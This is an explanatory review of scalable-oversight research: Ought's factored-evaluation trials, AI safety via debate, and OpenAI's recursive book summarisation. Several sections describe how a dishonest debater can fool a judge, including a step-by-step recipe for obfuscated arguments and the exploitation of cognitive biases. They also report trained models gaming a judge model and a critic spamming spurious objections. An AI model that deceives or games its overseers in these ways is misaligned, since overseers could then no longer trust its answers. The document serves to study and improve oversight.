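| Depth 0, fitted | 72nd | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Depth 1, fitted | 30th | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Depth 2, fitted | 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Depth 2, alternative | 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Depth 2, alternative | 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Depth 2, alternative | 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

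Judges could not guess the answers without evidence. At depth 0, their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged only 20 of the 51 claims correctly. At depth 2, the fitted system accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. It therefore judged 34 of the 49 claims correctly, compared with 25 if it had rejected every claim.

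### How fragile the result was

The two alternatives that used the 25th and 50th percentiles lost most of this advantage. At the 50th percentile, the median, the system was right about 27 claims, only two more than if it had rejected everything. The fitted results at depth 0 are another reason for caution, because the judges had no evidence there and the same choice of settings still produced perfect precision. The system accepted only two claims, and both happened to be true.

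The best setting at depth 2 was unusual in scoring each step by the 1st percentile of its judgements, which is almost the same as the lowest when there are about seven. A claim therefore passed only if hardly anyone gave any of its steps less than about 23%. A typical tree received around 32 judgements, and one sceptical judge could cause the claim to fail. This worked better than averaging because judges disagreed widely and tended to believe what they read. Most steps had a mean estimate above 50%, even when the expert had written a false claim.

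Judges who saw isolated steps could still sometimes tell that an argument had a bad one in it. Ought looked for trees with a step whose 25th-percentile estimate was below 25%, and found nine among the false claims but only one among the true ones, a difference that would be hard to explain by luck.

The experiment did not show that adding a layer helped. Ought said it couldn't tell from the results whether depths 1 and 2 differed significantly. Some depth-2 judges were also allowed more text, up to 400 characters of subclaims instead of 200 characters of quotes. Comparing depths 1 and 2 mattered more for iterated amplification than the comparison with depth 0. We would expect people to judge a claim better with some evidence than with none, but the theory requires that deeper trees let them judge things they otherwise couldn't.

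### A false claim that passed

One tree shows how judges could miss a bad argument with all its parts in front of them. The main claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. Four subclaims supported it:

- the reviewer stresses the film's political statements about Chinese history;
- the reviewer stresses its criticism of Chinese communism;
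- the reviewer describes a politically charged reception;
- the reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The subclaims seem to add up to the main claim, but they leave out what the reviewer was excited to see spread, which was the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The judges who assessed whether the subclaims supported the main claim missed this gap. The second expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed only quotes as rebuttals, and no quote from the review could show that evidence was missing.

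Ought examined the errors in detail at the setting with the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold. It listed nine false claims that passed, although the published precision implies eight. Judges failed to notice missing evidence in eight of the nine, and eight of the nine contained steps that were too complex.

The need for context also caused trouble. One false claim, that a film was about high-school activists, was supported by quotes in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from remarks scattered through the review, such as a mention that one character was a college graduate. The second expert could not fit enough of these remarks into a 200-character rebuttal.

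Twelve true claims failed at the same setting. For six of them, the evidence was indirect or ambiguous. For example, a critic might show admiration for a film through a paragraph of description without stating it in any one sentence. Ought hoped deeper trees would help with such cases. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed to eight of the twelve failures.

Ought listed several other flaws. Its staff wrote the claims and were told to choose ones that depth-2 trees would support best. Some participants judged more than one step of the same tree, though Ought excluded judgements that participants said this had affected. The instructions also changed slightly during the experiment.

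In the Alignment Newsletter in February 2020, Shah advised against reading too much into the low accuracy. He thought it might be specific to film reviews and that people could do better in settings with clearer answers. He may well be right, but Ought wanted to help with open-ended questions, such as which climate policies would work, and these are more like interpreting a subtle review than doing arithmetic.

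The weakest-link rule would also become harder to satisfy in larger trees. Ought hoped to reach depth 5 eventually, and a tree of that depth with three subclaims per claim would contain 121 steps. If judges wrongly rejected a valid step only 1% of the time, and their errors were independent, the system would still reject about 70% of true claims. Ought would have had to make individual judgements far more reliable or check only part of each tree, as in Most Interesting Branch.

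### Why Ought stopped

The film-review report appeared in January 2020 and recommended larger trees, better instructions and further tests. But when Ought introduced its forecasting work in October 2020, it said it had wrapped up its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019. The change was not obvious to outsiders at first, because in February 2020 Ought still described its work as small-scale and mostly with human experts.

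Ought turned to building Elicit, a software tool whose first version was for judgemental forecasting, meaning predictions that rely on people's judgement because there is too little data for a statistical model. Users could break a question into parts and enter rough probabilities, which Elicit combined into a full distribution. Ought planned for language models to take over more of the reasoning until they could suggest entire decompositions for the user to accept or reject.

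Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) argued that "human work is too expensive" to make good reasoning widely available. It also argued that copying people would probably not take a model far beyond human ability, and that reinforcement learning needs quick feedback, which long-range forecasts don't provide. Ought expected to have to combine these methods with "yet unproven approaches" such as factored cognition, factored evaluation or debate, so it had neither rejected the hypothesis nor claimed to have confirmed it. It called forecasting a proving ground for delegating thinking more generally.

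Ought explained more fully in August 2022, when it answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. It said that choosing a task for the earlier experiments had felt about as hard as choosing how to split it. Staff could have used essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, they often couldn't tell whether the method was at fault or a simpler task would have tested it better. They also thought the findings were unlikely to hold up in real use. Ought said a product would give it definite tasks and users who cared about the answers.

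By then Elicit had become a research assistant that helped people review scientific papers. Ought described it as an implementation of factored cognition. For example, to find out whether a study was double-blind, the system could split the question into whether the participants knew who was receiving the treatment and whether the researchers knew. It could keep splitting those questions until a small model only had to check whether one paragraph mentioned a placebo. More than 45,000 people had tried Elicit, and about 10,000 used it each month. This showed demand for the tool, but people could find it useful even if splitting questions didn't improve the answers. Ought acknowledged that it sometimes learned nothing new about alignment from the work that was most useful to users.

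Few people seem to have connected this explanation with the abandoned experiments. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) had announced the film-review results on the forum LessWrong. Around 2023, the alignment writer Wei Dai asked there whether this had been the last update. He said the results did not seem very conclusive and that Ought had talked about further experiments without reporting any. He also asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment methods that rely on factored cognition. In 2025 his question was still the only comment on the post.

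### Could small trials have settled the matter?

There is a good case that they could not have. Unlike a person in iterated amplification, Ought's participants had no trained model to answer their subquestions, so they had to work through every level by hand. Oracles partly made up for this, but an oracle who has read the whole text may know much more than a model partway through training.

The trials were also tiny compared with the trees the theory describes. Even a fairly shallow HCH tree can contain more than a million people, while the unfinished album-review tree had 22. If hard thinking takes thousands of small steps, groups this small would have failed whether or not factored cognition works in principle. A success would have been impressive, but a failure couldn't show whether the idea was wrong or the group was too small. Stuhlmüller had said of the early experiments that larger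 ones would be necessary.

If this defence is right and no affordable experiment with people can count against factored cognition, then no such experiment can give much confidence in it either. The small number of participants also doesn't explain all the difficulties. Judges disagreed about single steps in arguments that had only about four steps. Asking more people would average out random mistakes, but it wouldn't help where most of them overlooked the same gap, as they did with the banned film. On balance, the experiments are weak evidence about what an enormous tree could do, and somewhat stronger evidence that small, separate judgements are less reliable than the method needs.

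Jungwon Byun, Ought's chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, thought people could trade real-world examples for and against factorisation forever. The alignment researcher John Wentworth published a broad attack on it in 2022. Byun was more interested in how results should change the field's views, and asked what preregistration would look like, where researchers commit to their predictions and analysis before collecting data. Ought had set a threshold in advance for the film reviews but dropped it because the set-up differed too much from the earlier work it was based on. Ought had not specified how much better depth 2 should do than depth 1, or what result would count against the method.

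## Can debaters find the flaw in an argument too large to read?

Debate lets a judge test a huge tree of questions by following a single path through it. Ought's participants had to fill in their trees question by question and often couldn't finish, whereas a debate ends after a few exchanges. The method works only if the debaters know which path leads to a mistake. In OpenAI's experiments, human debaters often didn't know this, and theorists have since been working out which arguments debate can still handle.

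### One path through the tree

Irving, Christiano and Amodei came across debate while trying to understand amplification better, as they explained in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In a debate, two copies of a model take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A full comparison would cover beaches, weather, the cost of flights and much else. In amplification, the person would ask about each of these and combine the answers. The debaters discuss only the passport. If Alice wants to win and the passport is the best objection she can find, the judge has some reason to think Bali has no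 worse problem.

That inference fails if Alice argues badly. Barnes told Filan that a single transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the loser argued reasonably well. The debates are meant to supply a training signal, so that after many of them a model learns to give answers it can defend.

Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and amplification similarly assumes that it is harder than asking a question that exposes the lie. In ordinary amplification, a person or a model imitating one has to think of that question, but a debater can learn to raise objections that no person would have found. Debate was also easier to try out with people. Barnes pointed out that a tree of 30 questions needs 30 people who haven't seen the rest of it, while a debate needs only two debaters and a judge.

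### The original hope

To see how far debate could reach in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The yes-or-no questions that such a program can answer alone make up the class P. If a model also supplies evidence for its answer, the program can answer questions in NP, the class whose "yes" answers have evidence that is quick to check. With a debate, it can answer questions in PSPACE, the class that a computer can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

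For example, suppose the question is how many primes there are below a trillion. The judge can test one number for primality but not a trillion of them. Alice states a total for the whole range and a total for each half. If her overall total is wrong and the halves add up to it, at least one half is also wrong. Bob picks a wrong half, and Alice has to split it again. After about 40 rounds they reach a single number, which the judge tests.

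The proof assumes that Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half is wrong, and if he can't count the primes himself, he may have to guess. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. They hoped it showed that the models' skill, rather than the judge, would limit what debate could do.

Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels, and the two debaters argued for rival digits by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. However, the debaters could not lie about a pixel's value, and nobody had to interpret the pixels in words.

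### Debates about physics

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how OpenAI's Reflection team tried debate with people in the second half of 2019. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*, and one was about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. Unlike the debaters, the judges did not understand the physics. One debater argued honestly for the right answer, while the other defended a wrong one by any means the rules allowed.

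The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. It aimed to give honesty a clear and systematic advantage, not just to show that debate was better than nothing. The first debates, in free text, fell well short of this target. Judges recruited online rushed, and even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. The team later screened for judges who reasoned carefully but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

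The researchers repeatedly looked for tricks that let the dishonest debater win and changed the rules to stop them:

| What the dishonest debater did | The new rule |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Structured rounds, in which each debater lists a few claims, the other objects, and the next round deals with one disputed claim |
| Made true claims that were misleading when taken together | An extra question in each round about which answer the claims support, which the debaters can also dispute |
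| Changed the meaning of an ambiguous phrase to suit the objection | Cross-examination of an earlier copy of the debater |
| Kept returning to the same question to force a draw | Recursion payments, a small charge for choosing what to discuss next |
| Claimed to be more certain than the evidence allowed | Scoring rules that punish confident mistakes heavily |

Ambiguity was hard to deal with because each argument had to fit into 250 characters. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower, its displacement increases, and so water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but water spills over only if the displacement of the ice and air together increases, which it doesn't. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one could choose the meaning of "the iceberg" that made that step true.

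In cross-examination, the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when the original statement was made. The copy has no information about which step is under attack. If it defines "the iceberg" as only the ice, the opponent attacks the claim about spilling, and if it includes the air, the claim about displacement. If several copies give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. Saving a copy of a model is easy, but human debaters can't be copied, so they either went back and replayed the debate after a surprising answer or, in a version the team had not yet tested, left the answer to a teammate who had seen only the earlier part.

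In theory, cross-examination extends debate to NEXP, which includes questions whose "yes" answers have exponentially long proofs that a computer could check in exponential time. A long calculation can pass through stages too big to describe to the judge, and a dishonest debater could describe them loosely and fill in the details later. Cross-examination forces the debater to commit to any detail the opponent asks about. The NEXP result again assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

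Recursion payments relied on the debaters knowing more than the judge. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can pay to move towards it and earn the money back by exposing it, while one who is only stalling keeps paying and finds nothing.

The scoring rules were meant to keep debaters from gaining by overstating their confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, the honest debater says so, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever turns out closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Under a logarithmic score, the type the team adopted, the exaggeration gains a tiny amount in each of those 98 cases and loses about 260 times as much in each of the other two, so honesty scores better on average.

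### An argument with a flaw that nobody can find

One problem remained after all these changes. Barnes ran into it early on, when she argued both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual-motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, to argue that water would squirt further from one pipe. When she switched back to the honest side, she couldn't say what was wrong with that argument.

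Barnes and Christiano named the general problem in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). An obfuscated argument has a false conclusion, and both debaters know it. Only a few of its many steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks 20 steps will find it 2% of the time. Following a single path is worse if the honest debater has to guess at every fork. After ten forks with two branches each, the chance of reaching the mistake is less than one in 1,000.

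Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Fast tests can show that a number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of one like this. Suppose the debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors (other than itself):

1. The honest debater says it does, because a primality test says that it isn't prime, and gives a proof that the test is reliable.
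2. The dishonest debater says it doesn't, because it has no prime factor below some number N and none above it. This debater picks N so that a factor seems about equally likely on each side.
3. The honest debater knows that at least one of those two claims is false. Anyone who could always say which would be able to factorise RSA-2048.
4. The honest debater guesses, and the dishonest debater splits the chosen range in two again.
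5. The dishonest debater meanwhile says that the proof of the primality test has a mistake in it somewhere, though it's too long to say where.

The judge now has two long arguments, each with an opponent who says there's a mistake but can't find it. Every step of the honest argument will pass a check, and so will nearly every step of the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool anyone for long, because the proof of the primality test is fairly short and a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factorising. They were more worried about their physics questions. As far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every one they had studied, and they gave a recipe for doing it:

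1. Start with the answer you have to defend, true or not.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it's wrong.
3. Make sure an honest debater might plausibly have said it, and that it would support your answer.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies your answer, then do the same for each of those two claims.

If a debater wants to defend a false statement F, they can pick a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false, then claim "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can split both claims in the same way, using a new unknown statement for each. That makes four claims, still with exactly one false, and after ten rounds there are 1,024.

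Honest arguments could look much the same. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest answers to physics questions as trees of claims. Each tree was less than half complete but already had about 30 claims, and a mistake in any of a large number of them could undermine the whole argument. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side on the final claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

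A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the other side's argument was suspiciously complicated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but doubted it would be enough, because an expert who has solved many physics problems may just sense that an approach will get messy, which is hard to prove to a judge.

There was little experimental evidence for the problem. Barnes said in 2021 that the team had written several such arguments and looked them over, but had not established the effect in a way that should convince other people. The team also had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The logical construction leaves little doubt that obfuscated arguments exist, but it was still unknown how often a trained model would come up with one and how often its opponent would fail to answer it.

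### Why the problem also affects amplification

Amplification can go wrong in the same way, even though it has no opponent to deceive the judge. When a reader asked how the result affected the method, Barnes replied that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is splitting a question into subquestions that include some the model can't answer. For RSA-2048, the person might ask whether there is a factor below some number N and whether there is one above it. The model can't find either, so it answers no to both, and the person concludes that RSA-2048 has no factors. The 2018 puzzles avoided this because their program always split questions correctly. Barnes said that researchers can't always tell a bad tree of questions like this from a good one with a right answer unless they unpack the whole tree. She planned to write more on the subject, but a later reader couldn't find the post.

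Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters with limited computing power could still find the flaw in an argument with exponentially many steps, because models would have clever ways of representing the problem. They concluded that this was too optimistic. If the debaters can do only polynomial-time computation, they said, we can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have a proof of polynomial length that a judge can check quickly, with some random choices and a small chance of error. This limit is severe, because debaters who can go through a proof of that length could write it all out and have a model trained to imitate the judge check every line.

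Debate could still verify arguments that are small compared with the computation used in training, even if they're too big for an unaided person, and arguments robust enough to be right unless they contain many mistakes. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions couldn't be justified with either kind. Christiano cited the result in 2021 when he explained the limits of amplification.

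They also thought debate could hardly reach one kind of knowledge, the rules of thumb a model trusts because they worked on the training data. To defend such a rule step by step, the model would have to recall how well the rule did on each part of the data, and Barnes expected an efficient model to have thrown that information away. She and Christiano were looking at imitative generalisation as a way to fill this gap.

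### What theorists have recovered

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), avoids obfuscation by giving up the branching tree. The debaters have to write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater with limited computing power can then always win. For instance, a model defending a large piece of software would have to document every part well enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This is safe but takes a lot of work, and it loses the main attraction of debate, which was that nobody had to write down the whole argument.

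Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, brought the tree back and gave the debaters different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. He doesn't have to find a mistake.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong, and says whether it's too high or too low. The next round is about that subclaim.
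4. A person judges the last claim. Alice earns more the further off Bob was, but only if she named the right direction.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If she does the same in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point, so she earns very little. Bob can therefore win without knowing where the flaw is, whereas in the older form of debate he would have lost because he couldn't locate it.

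The guarantee for an honest Alice assumes that she can answer every question in her own tree and that her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies show a benefit, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of changing. If an argument instead depends on all 1,000 of its steps being right, ρ is 1,000, and even a 0.1% chance of error per step puts the limit at 100%, which guarantees nothing.

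If Alice is dishonest, Bob can beat her on average with a moderate amount of extra computing power, whether or not these assumptions hold. That amount grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so the number of subclaims has to stay small. Honest but fragile arguments also lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accepted this because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both depend on an unstable tree, and rejecting both is safer than accepting both.

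Barnes and Christiano had made an exception for robust arguments in 2020. The 2025 result makes that exception precise and shows how a debater with limited computing power could use it. It doesn't help with a long chain of physics claims in which any single error would invalidate the argument, unless the honest debater can find a more robust argument for the same answer. The paper's first version defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. A revision in July 2026 corrected the definition and credited the correction to three authors who were not on the original paper.

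In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice splits her claim into subclaims. Bob then either wins by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, or picks a subclaim at random using carefully chosen odds. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support her conclusion, and cites 66 of them. Her claim can be false only if at least a quarter of those 66 don't support the conclusion, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim. If she had cited only 50 papers, a single bad one would overturn her claim, and Bob would win by pointing this out.

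If the tree has three levels, each with the same odds, it has 970,299 claims at the bottom, and Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one on each attempt. About 190 attempts give him a 95% chance of reaching at least one. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does, whereas in the 2025 protocol Bob's winning strategy depended on Alice's and the guarantee held only on average.

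Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it can use human judgement only by asking one question at a time. In this model, random checking is essentially the best method, and it is practical only when the argument is sturdy. Barnes and Christiano had reached a similar conclusion in 2020. Further progress would require some assumption about how human judgements relate to each other, which theorists have so far avoided making.

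*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026) questions whether computation is the right thing to study. It argues that an AI's advantage over people is likely to come as much from having learned facts about the world that people haven't as from computation, so a theory of oversight should start from learning. Barnes had described the same gap with her example of a rule of thumb.

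Experiments have only begun to test these protocols. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models in prover-estimator debate on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They reported misaligned incentives despite carefully matching the rewards to the theory.

### Debates between language models

Most other experiments have tested whether a short debate helps a less capable judge choose the right answer. The judge can read everything the debaters write, so these experiments don't show whether debaters can find the flaw in an argument tree too large for the judge to read.

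Kenton, Janzer and colleagues summarised the early results in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In 2022, debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly improve judges' answers to questions about long texts. In 2023, debates helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. By 2024, language models could help weaker judges if the debaters had information the judge lacked, but results were mixed if everyone had the same information. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first gain from training models to debate, after an earlier attempt had failed.

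*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. In tests on code, logic and mathematics, debate did better only if the weak judge was above a certain level of ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined the judge's remaining errors. In 14 of 20 combinations of models and formats, at least 70% of those errors were wrong answers that the judge accepted.

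Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran the most informative training experiment so far. One model learns to play both Alice, who writes a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises it. The judge, a weaker model that stays fixed during training, votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but didn't use them in training.

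When Alice trained without Bob, the judge rewarded her more and more while her accuracy peaked and then fell, because she had learned to fool the judge. With Bob, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%, and stayed near that peak. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training Alice alone and training on the correct answers. A still weaker judge was easier to fool, but another round of debate made up for it.

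However, the researchers had to limit Bob to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, his criticisms grew longer and he won almost every debate, whether or not Alice was right. In a blog post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton said that even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. They didn't mind if Bob lied, since developers would use only Alice's first answer, but they worried that a word limit could prevent him from explaining a subtle mistake. Wells and colleagues found a similar problem in a separate experiment in 2026. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic also learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

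The DeepMind result is good evidence that an opponent makes a judge harder to fool. It is weaker evidence about obfuscated arguments, because a competition solution is short enough for the judge to read in full. The word limit would matter more in a larger debate, where Bob might need far more words to explain the flaw.

Experiments with human judges have fallen short of the 90% target of 2019. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged. Guessing would have given about 50%. Weighted voting, which combines several people's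 votes according to their confidence or reliability, took accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Irving and colleagues had suggested this sort of remedy in 2018.

Carro and colleagues found no such consistent benefit for AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance.

People can also reward the wrong kind of argument. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges sided with the debater who exploited a cognitive bias in 121 of 196 cases, or 62%. Noticing the bias didn't seem to protect them, since 8 of the 13 judges who alluded to it still chose that debater. Judges who based their decision on inconsistencies chose that debater in only 2 of 8 cases. Eight cases are too few to prove much, but cross-examination was designed to help judges look for inconsistencies.

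## Did recursive decomposition work when language models were trained with it?

Models trained with recursive decomposition wrote readable summaries of whole novels, but the summaries weren't as good as people's. In 2021 OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise books in pieces, and the people supervising the training didn't have to read the books. Mistakes built up as the model combined the pieces, and more training on the later stages didn't help. Models can now read a whole novel at once, so they no longer have to split it up to process it. Splitting still helps with some tasks, mostly those in which nearly every line of a long text matters.

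### Small trials

In 2019, while still running its experiments with people, Ought trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to break questions into subquestions. One system applied the model to Complex Web Questions, a set of questions that each need several facts, such as which of the physicist Ernest Rutherford's schools is the newest. The system looked up the subquestions on Google and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

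A second trial used numerical estimates. To estimate the number of cells in a certain tiny frog, for example, a person might divide the frog's volume by the volume of one cell. GPT-2's steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. This measure may be a little too strict, since a different decomposition isn't necessarily wrong, but GPT-2 also needed rigidly formatted examples to learn anything. Ought called the two results "initial (weak) evidence" that training models to decompose questions might be promising.

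EleutherAI, a research collective that builds open language models, tested GPT-3 on arithmetic without training it further. Each prompt contained ten examples, which showed either only the answer or every step. With the steps shown, (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9 became (2 + 4 × 8) × 9, then (2 + 32) × 9, then 34 × 9, then 306. A harder task used functions defined by several calls to simpler functions, so the calls formed a branching tree. For these, GPT-3 listed the necessary calls in one step and combined their results in another.

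| Levels | Nested sums, step by step | Nested sums, directly | Branching functions, split up | Branching functions, directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% | 22% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% | 0.9% | 0% |

Splitting the problems helped at every level, but accuracy fell quickly as they grew, especially when they branched. At three levels, nearly half of the step-by-step answers to the nested sums were malformed, often because GPT-3 got the brackets wrong. Mistakes in the sample prompt that EleutherAI published may have lowered the branching scores. For example, the prompt works out 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 as 35 + 38.

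On MathQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice word problems, GPT-3 scored 21% to 22%, while guessing would have given 20%. Adding worked solutions to the prompt made no real difference. EleutherAI suspected that the solutions left out the hard part, such as seeing that a problem calls for multiplying speed by time.

### Summarising a book in pieces

OpenAI's book project was far larger. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 to summarise novels, with Christiano and Leike managing the team. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly 1,500 words (a token is a word or part of one), while the books averaged over 100,000 words. The method therefore built a tree of summaries:

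1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, preferably at a break between paragraphs. An average book has about 200 passages.
2. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens. It also sees as many of the summaries of earlier passages as will fit.
3. The program joins 10 to 13 of these summaries together, and the model summarises the result. This leaves about 20 summaries.
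4. The process repeats until there is one summary of the whole book, usually after three rounds of combining.

A single model wrote the summaries at every point in the tree. To train it, the researchers picked one point and showed a paid labeller the text the model would see there. The labeller either wrote a summary for the model to copy or chose the better of two summaries the model had written. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then used its predictions as the reward for training the summariser with reinforcement learning. Each summary was rewarded separately, so the quality of the final summary did not affect the rewards for the summaries it was built from.

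Training began with summaries of each book's opening passages, because the higher levels were useless until the lower summaries made sense. It then added the first combined summary and finally the rest of the tree.

Labellers needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks took. In the time they spent on 100,000 small demonstrations and comparisons, they could have summarised at most 2,000 whole books.

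However, the figure of 50 compares a whole book with one small task. Summarising one passage took about 6.5 minutes, including reading time, so a person would have needed nearly 22 hours to summarise all 200 passages in a book, longer than it takes to read the book and summarise it in the ordinary way. The method saved time because the model did the other tasks in the tree, and Ought's participants had no such help.

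### Results on 40 new books

For the main test, Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which were in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book, and each wrote a summary. They then rated the models' summaries, and each other's, from 1 to 7.

On average, the best model's summaries were much worse than those written by people, but over 5% of them received a 6 and over 15% received a 5. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), gives 6 as about the average score for summaries written by people. Each model wrote three summaries per book, so 5% is only about six summaries out of 120.

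The summaries often read like lists of events. Labellers said the model confused characters, attributed actions to the wrong person and missed the point of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president. Another, by a model trained only to copy, interrupted its account of his political career to introduce a woman called Laura who had breast cancer.

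Non-fiction was easier. All six non-fiction books among the 40 ranked in the top 11 by average rating, and two of them took the top two places. This fits the idea that splitting works better when a text's main points are explicit, though six books is a small sample.

The project also gave some evidence on whether to train a model to imitate its overseer or to produce work the overseer approves of. The largest model did significantly better on whole books when it was trained on comparisons as well as demonstrations. In a separate test on opening passages, a smaller model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations, and labellers could make comparisons about three times as fast. But reinforcement learning also taught the model odd habits, such as a strong tendency at one point to begin summaries by saying that some character "reflects".

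OpenAI called the project the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques. It also claimed the best results so far on BookSum, a collection of books with reference summaries. It amended a similar claim about NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and films, after learning of earlier work with better results.

### How close was this to iterated amplification?

Wu and colleagues described their method as a specific form of iterated amplification, with two differences. A fixed program split the task, whereas in amplification a person or model decides what to ask. They also trained from the bottom of the tree upwards instead of using the entire tree from the start. They said the method could also count as recursive reward modelling if the lower summaries are there to help a person judge the higher ones.

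Wu and colleagues also left out part of the distillation. They never trained the book model to summarise a whole book in one pass, so it needed the full tree every time. They explained that a single model would have required a much larger context window (the amount of text it can read at once). A single model also wouldn't have saved much computation, since most of it went into summarising the original passages.

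Another departure, which matters more for oversight, is that labellers judged each summary only against the text directly below it, which at the higher levels consisted of other summaries. If a low-level summary said that the hero died when he only fainted, a labeller higher up would have marked down a summary that said he survived, even though it was right about the book. At those levels, labellers were judging how well the model summarised its own earlier writing, rather than using the model's help to judge summaries of the book.

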